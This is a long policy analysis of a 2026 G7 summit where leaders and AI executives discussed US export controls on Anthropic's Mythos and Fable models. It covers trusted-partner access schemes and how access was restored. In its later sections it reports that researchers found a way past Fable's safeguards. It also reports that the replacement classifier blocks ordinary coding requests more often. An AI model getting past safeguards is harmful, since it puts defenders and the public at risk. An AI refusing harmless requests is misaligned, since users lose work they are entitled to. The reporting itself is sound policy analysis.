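The lunch took place behind closed doors, and some accounts of what was said there are better sourced than others. Axios says it confirmed the main remarks of Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, and some guests spoke to reporters afterwards under their own names. Other details, including much of what Amodei proposed, come from the American broadcaster CNBC, which relied on two unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Many outlets repeated CNBC's report, but it is still a single account.

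Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over advanced AI. He said he understood why countries wanted to keep the technology from hostile actors but that democracies should stand together, according to Financial News' *Anthropic CEO Tells G7 Leaders to Resist the Temptation of AI Fragmentation* (2026), a Korean summary of Financial Times reporting. CNBC reported that he and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. According to CNBC's sources, cited in The Indian Express' *AI industry leaders at G7 Summit call for US-led coalition*, Amodei named three areas of cooperation: "structured access" to frontier models, trade in chips and critical components that excludes China, and joint work on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence.

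None of these reported remarks includes a request that Trump withdraw the order. Structured access, which means opening a model to approved users on agreed conditions, would still have given Anthropic much of what it needed. By presenting this as a policy for all democracies, Amodei could press for the return of his foreign customers without contesting the president's decision in front of other leaders. His proposal also offered the administration something, because trade without China fitted its aims.

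Hassabis made the most direct case for institutions. He said "everyone's been talking about" a standards body, and he wanted one that was led by the United States and worked closely with other democracies. He added that in 10 or 20 years people would look back and see that they had been in "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the approach of AI that far surpasses human abilities. If he is right, governments have little time to build such a body.

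Altman called for "an international forum for discussion that establishes globally accepted standards for testing". The forum would also publish impartial expert analysis of models' capabilities and risks, and give governments a place to cooperate. He told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He supported Amodei, his main rival, and said that every country at the table should have AI tools for cyber defence. He also said that OpenAI would obey American law while recognising the sovereignty of the other democracies present. This assurance gave the allies little protection, because another order like the one in June would bind OpenAI just as it had bound Anthropic.

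In remarks quoted by Axios, Altman called for an international forum but did not say who should lead it. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that the United States would. Lehane also explained how such a body could help with access, saying in remarks reported by Axios that creating standards would be one way for countries to keep their access to frontier models.

He seems to think that a government worried about a model could then apply an agreed test. If the model passed, the home government could allow its export to countries that followed the same standards, and if it failed, the developer would know what to fix. This might have helped in June, when no outside body had the standing to decide how serious the fault in Fable's safeguards was. But it is unclear from the published remarks whether a pass would oblige Washington to allow exports, or whether allies could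 challenge a failure. Without such rules, the country leading the body could still withhold a model that had passed.

Two executives from outside the United States were more concerned with dependence itself. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, said that one of the main subjects had been how countries can secure a supply of AI technology that they control. He said that when supply chains are intertwined, a country has to ask whether its suppliers can cut it off. This had come up many times, he said, mostly from the non-American side, according to Infocom, a Greek technology news site. Gomez told the gathering that the G7 should aim to produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the most capable. He was referring to the United States and China as the only two major AI powers.

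Mensch and Gomez both sell alternatives to American models, and the order had given them a strong sales argument. But one European executive, Uljan Sharka of the Italian company Domyn, told Politico that he did not blame Trump, The National reported. He thought Anthropic had forced the government to act by advertising how good its models were at finding software flaws.

Gomez told the Associated Press that a "number of proposals" had come up for working together across the G7, and that "the consensus was we need something" (*French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate*, WGAU, 2026). Lehane was more definite, saying that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for safety standards and that non-American leaders accepted that the United States could lead in setting them. Both men attended, but Lehane's company favoured the forum, and the other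 companies did not immediately respond when Axios asked what had been discussed.

### What the leaders said

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, appealed to mutual interest and supported testing. "We test planes before flying them," she said at the lunch, according to Reuters, and she suggested that Europe and the United States could lead in AI as they do in aviation safety. Aviation authorities in both places ground unsafe aircraft for stated technical reasons, so the comparison let her accept American caution while implying that Europe should share in judging safety. She also reminded the Americans that Europe was becoming a leading market for AI in industry.

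Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, was less specific. He said publicly that he hoped for "intensive co-ordination with the American government" because the technology's potential should be available to all countries. He added that Europe had to catch up.

According to unnamed people with knowledge of the discussion, Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, was worried about the American decision and argued that democracies need access to AI models to protect critical infrastructure. India had a direct interest because Anthropic had announced earlier in June that it would extend Project Glasswing, its programme for using its cybersecurity models defensively, to selected Indian organisations, including government bodies that guard critical systems. Modi's complaint shows that the order had also upset a country outside the G7 that Washington might want on its side against China.

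Carney reportedly agreed at the lunch that the United States could lead a coalition on AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, which relies on CNBC's unnamed sources. His office did not respond to requests for comment. This position is compatible with what he had said in Ireland, although it sounds like a retreat. A country can accept American leadership on standards because it needs American models now, and still build or buy alternatives for the future.

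Macron was the most outspoken leader in public. At his closing press conference, he called it "a good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of the most advanced models, but criticised their response as "in some regards strictly nationalist". When a reporter asked whether the other members had requested access to Anthropic's models, Macron said he had strongly urged the United States not to keep such AI to itself.

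Macron's main argument appealed to American commercial interests rather than to Trump's concern for French hospitals or banks. If Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, he said, America's leading AI companies would suffer, because nobody would buy AI that might stop working at any moment. This is plausible, since customers who rely on a product every day have good reason to avoid a supplier that can cut off access without notice. But a government convinced that a model was a working cyberweapon might still accept the lost sales. For that case, Macron proposed that the members' security agencies cooperate first, so that governments could deal with one another smoothly on cybersecurity. He also promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

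Trump called the meeting "excellent". He told reporters that AI was "going to be the biggest thing ever" and could be both great and bad, so "we have to be careful with it, but we're leading China". In the comments Axios reported, he made no promise about access, did not reply directly to Macron and did not rule out a change in policy. The US could be careful and stay ahead of China while still sharing models with some allies.

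The leaders did not agree on a framework. They discussed common principles on access but made no joint declaration about it, according to DPA's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* (2026). In a separate statement, they asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Macron said that the talks had made progress and that several democratic powers would start building a platform for common standards in the coming months. He also expected progress on wider access "in coming weeks", according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He did not say what Trump had told him that justified this expectation.

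### The Deauville precedent

According to Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, company heads had taken part in a formal session of a G7 summit only once before, in 2011 at Deauville, also in France, when the group included Russia and was called the G8. President Nicolas Sarkozy wanted governments to discuss their role in regulating the internet. He gathered the industry for a two-day forum in Paris just before the summit, and some of its leading figures then met the heads of government. The Deauville declaration set out broad principles for the internet, including freedom, privacy, respect for intellectual property and protection from crime, but left each member to decide what they required at home.

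The Deauville leaders could agree on such a text because it did not require any of them to reverse a decision. At Evian, the allies wanted one member to change an order already in force, and a statement in favour of openness would not have restored anyone's access. Internet executives in 2011 had mostly wanted governments to hold back from regulation, whereas the heads of the American AI laboratories asked governments to set up and run an institution. Common rules had become commercially valuable to the laboratories because their customers now risked losing a service when one government had no agreed way of judging it.

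Kirton also contrasts the Evian lunch with the Business 7, the G7's official business group, which presents recommendations on many subjects and asks the leaders to adopt them. The lunch dealt only with AI and brought the leaders together with the heads of the companies concerned, which made it better suited to an urgent dispute.

### What the leaders' meeting added

An ally that objects to an American export control would normally go through its foreign or trade ministry. A foreign ministry usually deals with the State Department, but the Commerce Department had sent the letter to Anthropic at Trump's direction. At Evian, the allies could speak to Lutnick on Monday and to Trump on Wednesday without going through officials who might soften or delay the message.

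Governments could also ask for AI access together at the summit. France was in a weak position alone, because Trump was threatening a 100 per cent tariff on French wine unless a European digital tax was dropped. A request from France alone could easily have become part of that negotiation. The European Commission, Germany and India made similar points at the summit, which made it harder for Washington to treat access as a favour to one country in return for concessions.

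The summit's fixed date put pressure on both sides. Anthropic tried to settle before the leaders met, and American officials needed something to tell the allies by Monday evening. But such a deadline works less well when the host has other priorities. France wanted American support on Ukraine and got a strong joint statement, which a public row over AI on the last day might have spoiled. Trump was able to go home without deciding anything about the models.

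Because the lunch was private, the allies could press Trump without appearing to humiliate him, and he could change course later without appearing to give in. But outsiders cannot check what the allies asked of him or what he offered, which makes it harder to judge whether the lunch influenced his later decisions.

The programme also allowed only two hours for the lunch. Even without the guest countries, seven national leaders, von der Leyen and twelve executives would have had six minutes each. That was enough to state a position, but not to examine Amazon's report on Fable or work out who should qualify as a trusted partner. Ministries are slower but have specialists who can do such work, and leaders at a summit can at best instruct them to begin.

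### Should companies have a seat?

The companies' presence was itself controversial, partly because they stood to gain financially. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all wanted to sell to G7 governments, and two of the three were heading for large stock market flotations, as Nusca pointed out. Stable access to allied markets would raise their value. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* adds that the rules they requested could keep out competitors, because safety tests, audits and legal compliance cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. The presence of Mistral and Cohere reduced this risk somewhat, because they wanted to persuade leaders to rely less on the American companies.

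A related worry is that executives answer to shareholders, while the decisions under discussion affect entire populations. Axios observed that the G7 had treated the executives as peers of heads of state. Altman conceded that no single laboratory should be making the decisions and that "the citizens of the free world make the rules". Very few citizens could get the access he had, however, and taking part in the discussions gives influence even to guests who cannot approve a text.

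Anthropic was still negotiating with the Trump administration when Amodei sat down beside Macron. From Washington's point of view, a company under a national security order was bargaining with the government in front of foreign leaders, one of whom was campaigning for wider access to the company's product. Other companies might learn to seek foreign allies whenever a regulator at home displeases them. The lunch was fairly open, since Trump and Lutnick heard Amodei and could answer him. Macron's separate talks with Amodei are harder to defend on those grounds.

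The case for inviting the executives is that they know the technology and control access to it. Kirton notes that no G7 leader was an expert on AI and that all knew only a little about its latest developments. On the eve of the lunch, he argued that executives could tell Trump that American cybersecurity depends on exchanging critical information with trusted G7 partners, which he might not accept from an ally. Al Majalla is suspicious of the companies' motives but accepts that they may understand the risks better than anyone, because they see a model's abilities before governments do. The companies also run the service, so if Trump had agreed at the table to readmit French hospitals, Amodei would have been the one to say whether Anthropic could do it that week.

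These are good reasons to ask the companies what their models can do and how they could control access. They are weaker reasons to let the companies propose who should set the standards, because knowing how a model works gives a company no special authority to decide which country should lead. The leaders could also have got much of the technical advice elsewhere. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no product to sell, had helped to test Fable, but the published guest list for the lunch included only company executives.

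## How a trusted-partner scheme for model access could work

### What the allies proposed

Allied delegations raised a "trusted partners" plan with Howard Lutnick over dinner at Evian, but nobody has published a text of it. The Financial Times reported the plan first. Unnamed diplomats then told Reuters that it would exempt a limited number of partners from the American ban on foreign users, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. The diplomats did not say whether a partner would be a country or a company. According to Al Bayan's Arabic-language report *ماكرون يبحث عن طريقة لتجاوز حظر ترامب على نماذج «أنثروبيك»*, a diplomat told Bloomberg that partners would undergo formal vetting to show that they posed no risk to national security. The diplomat did not say which government would do the vetting.

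The American side agreed to nothing. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* described the talks as exploratory. *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), in the conservative American outlet Human Events, relayed a report on 16 June that the administration would refuse the allies access. Clubic, a French technology site, wrote that Washington had also rejected a separate exemption for Britain sought by Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and that several delegations saw this as a reason to negotiate together. Clubic gave no source for the rejection of Britain's request, so it is less certain than the talks.

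### What became of the proposal

President Macron correctly predicted that access would widen within weeks, but the G7 had not adopted a trusted-partner scheme by late November 2026, the date of the latest published evidence.

Commerce restored access to Mythos for a list of organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. This ended the ban from which partners would have been exempt and made the scheme much less urgent. In mid-July, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) still described the trusted-partner programme only as a "reported initiative". But Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again, as *Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a repost of an Axios article, pointed out.

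The US government was also using the same term for its own programme. The executive order of 2 June invited developers to "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access, as quoted in The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*. Later that month, according to *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026), OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal way of releasing models.

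In July the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies coordinate the repair of software flaws. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people told CNBC the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new frontier models. Quartz (2026) took CNBC's report to mean that developers would need the government's approval before including partners in a launch. The White House said participation was voluntary, and an official said it did not approve private companies' releases. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as highly sought after in corporate America, though its headline suggests the rules were unclear.

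The allies went on negotiating separately. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access to Mythos in late May, and the two sides then spent months arguing over the type and scope of that access. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, but not the newer Mythos 5.1. The European Commission credited its "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and did not mention the G7.

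Britain's AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, but it did not receive version 5.1 either. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced the change the next day. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

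The British arrangement is the closest any G7 ally is known to have come to trusted-partner status, but it only allows one government institute to test models before release and does not give users such as British hospitals access to them.

The latest agreement between the United States and its partners is mostly about protecting technology. On 15 November the United States and nine other members of Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). Japan and the United Kingdom were the only other G7 countries to sign, although the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica in June.

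The declaration's preamble recognises the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". Its firmer language is on security, with signatories promising to strengthen their safeguards against theft and illicit transfer, as Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* explains. None of its five proposed working groups is explicitly about access to models, though the group on adopting AI in key sectors could take it up. The signatories have therefore accepted security duties without receiving a right to use any model. Head Topics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia* reports that the American congresswoman was still calling that month for priority access for Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, America's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

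### What a scheme would have to decide

A government could give trusted status to countries, organisations or individuals. Trusting a whole country is simple to administer and reaches small users, such as a town's water company, that would never get onto a list of approved organisations. But it also lets in any front company registered there. Vetting organisations one by one deals with that problem but takes a great deal of work. Vetting individuals is stricter still, and a developer would need to identify the person behind every request, which Anthropic could not do in June.

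The United States, the allied government and the developer could share the work of vetting users. American intelligence agencies know most about front companies, and the developer can see suspicious patterns of use. The allied government knows better than either which of its own hospitals and power companies matter most. It could nominate users, while the United States kept a veto and the developer monitored accounts.

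Partners would also need to know which models the scheme covers. The June executive order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). WilmerHale, another law firm, expected those criteria to be a focus of debate (*New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, 2026). If the test remains secret, an ally cannot tell in advance whether the next model will be restricted. At Evian the leaders agreed to pursue common standards for assessing AI models, which might eventually give allies some say in the test. A scheme that lists models by name instead can be out of date at the next release, as ENISA found with Mythos 5.1.

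Partners would have to meet security requirements in return for access. A partner that holds a copy of the weights has to guard the building, the computers and the staff. A remote user should instead check who logs in, keep records, report stolen accounts and not use the answers to train a rival model. Partners could also promise to share the flaws they find, so the United States would benefit directly from each partner it admitted.

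The terms for ending access would be the hardest to agree on. If a thief has taken over a partner's account, the developer should close it within minutes. A fault in the model is harder to handle, because repairing it may mean withdrawing the model from partners who have done nothing wrong. Allies would want notice and reasons first, but a government that believed the model could produce a working cyberweapon would not want to wait. The two sides might agree on a short notice period with an exception for emergencies, but Washington considered the June order an emergency, so the exception would probably have covered it.

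### Country tiers in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has already written a scheme that sets access by country. On 13 January 2025, a week before it left office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most powerful closed models, anywhere in the world, but exempted America's closest partners from much of this requirement. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes how it worked.

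The rule sorted the world into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 partners, including every other G7 country. Tier 3 contained China, Russia, Iran and about 20 other places. Everyone else was in Tier 2, including 17 of the EU's 27 member states, so German and Polish companies had different rights despite sharing a single market.

Each Tier 2 country had a chip quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 high-end processors, which it could double by giving certain assurances to the American government. For model weights, there were in effect only two groups. A company headquartered in Tier 1 could receive them without a licence, as long as it was not located in a Tier 3 country. A company headquartered anywhere else had to apply for a licence, and officials would review the application with a presumption of denial.

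The control applied to closed models (those whose weights are not published) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. That was about double what the most advanced models of the time had needed, so no existing model was affected. The threshold could rise as open-weight models improved, because the rule exempted any closed model trained with less computation than it would take to match the best open-weight model. Controlling such a model would have achieved little.

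Some conditions still applied under Tier 1 status. Before sending weights abroad, the exporter had to make sure that the recipient would store them in a facility that met standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff screening. But the rule exempted the "permanent regular employees" of Tier 1 companies from the deemed-export controls on weights, regardless of nationality.

Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to meet the security standards. They never had to, because the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, the month most of its duties were due to start. Under this design, a partner could at least read the conditions in a published regulation and know the deadlines in advance. But the rule covered copies of model weights, and Commerce did not then treat remote use as an export. Anyone borrowing the tiers for a service like Mythos would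 have to rewrite the security duties for customers who never hold the weights.

### The named list in Annex A

Lutnick's letter of 26 June 2026 partly reopened access to Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations listed in Annex A of the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Everyone else remained shut out, and even the listed organisations did not regain access to Fable 5, according to Axios, which saw the letter.

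The design removed the need to check each user's nationality. Commerce now trusted the organisation and, by extension, its employees, so Anthropic only had to recognise a customer's account.

The list gave its members little security. Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. Axios reported no criteria for joining, no right to be given reasons and no right of appeal. Commerce may well have been right that the safeguards against diversion were appropriate, but an organisation left off the list had no way of knowing what it would need to change.

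The list also did little for allies. Business Standard reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved even after Washington eased the restrictions. The annex mattered for only four days before Commerce lifted the controls altogether, so there is no record of how it would have applied to a merger, a new subsidiary or a partner that had broken the rules.

### Access chosen by the developer

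Before the government stepped in, Anthropic chose Mythos users itself. It previewed the model in April 2026 and offered it to vetted institutions through Project Glasswing so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. *UE obține acces la Mythos 5* (Sfrijan, 2026) reports that the first users were almost all American. Anthropic then widened the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Clubic, citing the Financial Times, names France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among them. It says these organisations already had access when the June order came, but Axios describes the expansion as something Anthropic had promised.

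A developer can move faster than a ministry and can watch how each partner uses the model. But it chooses among its own customers, and CNBC reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have often included major business clients in their early-access groups. A developer also does not have to justify a refusal. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic offered no explanation when it did not give Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute.

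OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra differently, dividing access by the model's abilities as well as by customer. According to its announcement, it began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and business customers to follow over the next few days. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would have the full cyber abilities. It planned to admit more organisations and loosen the safeguards for them through Daybreak, its counterpart to Glasswing. Sfrijan reports that ENISA had access to Astra before it received Mythos 5.

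Under this method, a company can use a model to summarise its contracts without being a trusted partner. But the method works only if the safeguards hold, and Commerce's complaint about Fable was that someone had found a way past them.

### An invented example: a German bank

Suppose a bank in Frankfurt wants to use Mythos 5 to search its payment software for flaws. Its security team consists of Germans, two Indians and a Chinese engineer, all permanent employees, plus a Brazilian contractor hired for six months. A bank in Warsaw runs the same software.

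The Diffusion Rule, read literally, would not have affected the Frankfurt bank, because the bank wants to use the model remotely. If Commerce applied the same tiers to remote access, the bank would qualify through its German headquarters. All its permanent staff could use the model, including the Chinese engineer, but the contractor probably could not. The Warsaw bank would need a licence and would probably be refused, because Poland was in Tier 2. The Frankfurt bank could still send the Warsaw bank a fix for any flaw it found in their shared software, but the Warsaw bank could not use Mythos to examine its own systems.

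Under a list like Annex A, the bank's employees could use Mythos only if Lutnick had named the bank, and its German address would not help. If he had named it, every employee would have access, again including the Chinese engineer, because the letter made no distinction between foreign nationalities. The contractor's access would still be uncertain, for the same reason as before. A bank in Warsaw would be no worse off than one in Frankfurt, since each would need its own entry and could lose it the next day.

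Under Glasswing, the bank would apply to Anthropic, and its contract would determine which staff could log in. The Straits Times reported that no European bank had received Mythos as of mid-June, so the bank might have waited some time. If CNBC's sources are right, it would also have needed Washington's approval since July. The bank could use the public version of Astra to review code and draft repairs without joining any programme. But searching for serious flaws can involve testing how an attacker would exploit them, and the bank might need OpenAI to admit it to the restricted group for that work.

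The Diffusion Rule, Annex A and the developers' programmes would not protect the bank from another order like the one of 12 June, because they determine who gets access but don't limit Commerce's power to send the developer a new letter. To protect the bank, the United States would have to promise its partners notice, or at least promise not to withdraw a model from all of them because of a problem with one.

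### Is such a scheme worth having?

The best reason for a scheme is shared defence, which Ursula von der Leyen appealed to at Evian. A flaw that a bank in Frankfurt finds may also exist at a bank in New York, and both can repair it if the first bank reports it. Some evidence suggests that the models help find such flaws. Narayan said in October that two British government pilots had used frontier AI to identify more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. He was promoting the policy, and some of these may turn out to be harmless, but the findings would be useful even if only a small share were real.

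Supporters also expect reliable access to make the allies less eager to build rival models. Macron made the commercial version of this argument at Evian. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian developer Cohere, told Axios that governments will use American technology where possible and "build around what we can't". Cohere benefits from that attitude, but Bitter also finds that the other G7 members intend to pursue both cooperation and independence. Partner status would probably slow spending on alternatives only if the allies believed it would last.

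Each new partner is another place from which access can leak. The White House's earlier complaint about a Mythos user with Chinese ties concerned this kind of risk. A scheme with hundreds of members would also have many more accounts that could be stolen. David Wroe of Good Ancestors, an Australian organisation, told Trahan's interviewer that Australia wants to be first in line, but that he understands why American companies and officials are careful. The risk of leaks is a reason to monitor partners closely and start with a small group, but a weak reason to exclude allies altogether, since an American company's account can be stolen too.

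Poorer countries would have a stronger complaint. Of the five guest countries at Evian, South Korea was in Tier 1 of the Diffusion Rule, and Brazil, Egypt, India and Kenya were in Tier 2. A hospital in Nairobi may run the same software as one in Lyon but have fewer people to defend it. It would benefit from fixes that partners published, but it could not use the model to search its own systems for flaws. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the declaration's signatories of building "an exclusive small circle". China has an obvious interest in saying so, but a scheme limited to rich countries would make the charge easier to believe. The G7 could partly answer it by reserving places for hospitals and utilities in poorer countries, much as Anthropic, acting on its own, planned to include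 Indian organisations in Glasswing.

The allies might regret a scheme that formalised their dependence on the United States. Clubic expected Washington to define trusted status and to be able to revoke it alone. The United States could then threaten to revoke that status in an unrelated dispute, such as one over the EU's rules for technology companies. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told reporters in July that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation" in its technology talks with Washington. Narayan was confident that British testing would continue, but said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

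The allies depend on American models with or without a formal scheme, and in June they had no agreed terms to hold Washington to. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should take part in setting the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed". A scheme with published criteria, reasons for removal and a notice period would leave the allies better placed than they were on 12 June. A scheme that only put them on a list would give them little more than temporary access, because an American official could remove them at any time.

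## How access was restored, and what part the G7 played

### The talks and the letter of 26 June

Anthropic and the US government were already negotiating when the Evian summit opened. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, the company's technical staff had met officials almost every day since the order arrived on Friday 12 June. Senior technical staff were due at the Commerce Department in Washington on Monday 15 June, as the leaders gathered in France.

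Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its computing power, later met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) cites people familiar with the talks who said that chief executive Dario Amodei's hands-off role helped reduce friction. Lutnick had addressed the original order to Amodei but sent both letters ending it to Brown. Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns.

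The US first eased the restrictions on 26 June, nine days after the leaders' lunch with the AI companies. In a letter, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to "certain trusted partners" without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, said these partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in June.

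Lutnick gave "significant progress" in the talks as his reason. He mentioned one promise by the company, to cooperate with the government on standards, protocols and releases for the two models. Axios noted that he did not elaborate. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that all other requirements would "remain in effect until further notice". Fable 5, the public version, therefore stayed offline.

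### The letter of 30 June and the return of service

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists three conditions from a copy of the letter that Reuters saw. Anthropic agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
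- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick wrote that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments. No published account of the letter gives a deadline or a test of compliance, which leaves Lutnick to judge whether Anthropic has met them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the bargain in more detail. Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, with its engineers on hand during the tests. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this continued nearly two years of cooperation on testing.

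Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July through Anthropic's products, with access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. Mythos 5 was available again only to a set of American organisations. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government to extend access to the other members of Project Glasswing, in the United States and abroad. Serving the foreign members no longer legally required a licence, but Anthropic was still not doing so without the government's agreement.

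### The case for the bilateral talks

If the talks in Washington were decisive, access should have returned in steps as Anthropic fixed problems or made commitments, and the terms should have addressed the government's complaints. The record fits this well, since officials stated their condition during the talks and both letters cite the company's commitments.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors exchanges with the model and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic says that in over 99 per cent of cases the classifier stops the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported. Fable passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often than before during ordinary coding and debugging. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old safeguards and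 the new ones, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

If the old safeguards were as strong as that praise suggests, the new classifier may have removed little danger. Anthropic's own tests support this reading, since several weaker models found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the one piece of attack code that Fable had produced. But a US official told Axios that government specialists had judged Anthropic's first changes insufficient. Either the fault was serious enough to need several attempts, or the government wanted a visible concession before it relented, and in both cases the talks in Washington decided the outcome.

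The repair alone cannot explain the letter of 26 June, because that letter released the model with fewer safeguards. Lutnick based that decision partly on who the users were. Even after 30 June, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic had strong reasons to accept loose terms. It had filed to go public, and in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) points out that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed the listing. The risk that the government might switch off the company's models at will could also have obstructed it.

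### The case for the G7

The first exemption went to American institutions and not to allied users, which suggests that allied pressure at Evian was not decisive. Allied delegations had approached Lutnick at the opening dinner about an exemption for trusted partners, but the one he then wrote left out their hospitals and banks. Semafor reported the same day that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington.

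His use of "trusted partners" is weak evidence of allied influence, because President Trump's executive order of 2 June had already used the phrase. The three conditions of 30 June all concern Anthropic's duties to the US government, and none gives an allied government information or a say. Anthropic's account of the settlement does not mention the summit. The company had a motive to credit Washington because it still had to work with the US government, but it also thanked researchers and industry partners.

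The timing is better evidence that the G7 helped. On 17 June President Macron predicted progress on access "in coming weeks", and Fable was available again two weeks later. He may have heard something encouraging from Trump or Lutnick, or he may have based the prediction on the talks in Washington, which Reuters had reported two days earlier.

The scope of the second letter is also evidence that the allies had influence. Lutnick lifted the requirement for the whole world, as they had wanted, when he could have added American organisations to his approved list or readmitted only Americans to Fable. But a practical problem could also explain his choice. Anthropic had shut out everyone in June because it could not check nationality, and an American-only Fable would have needed the same check.

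The summit may still have shortened the ban by showing Trump and three cabinet members how much it was damaging foreign trust in American companies. Such influence is hard to trace when the conversation is private. An official's testimony would help to establish it, as would evidence that Commerce dropped a plan for an American-only release after the lunch, but neither has appeared. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that Evian added to the pressure on an administration already negotiating an end to the ban.

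### The experts' open letter

On 14 June a group of security specialists published the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. They asked the government to lift the controls and commit to an open, scientific way of assessing AI risks. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, led the effort. The letter had over 40 signatures that evening, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* later counted more than 120. Signatories included security executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos.

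The signatories argued that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports Stamos as saying that the White House was alarmed because Fable could write a "proof of concept", a short demonstration that a flaw is real. Attackers can use it as a blueprint, but defenders need it to understand what to fix. Stamos said only the Mythos versions could turn it into a complete automated attack. The signatories added that other models, including Chinese ones, could do what Fable had done.

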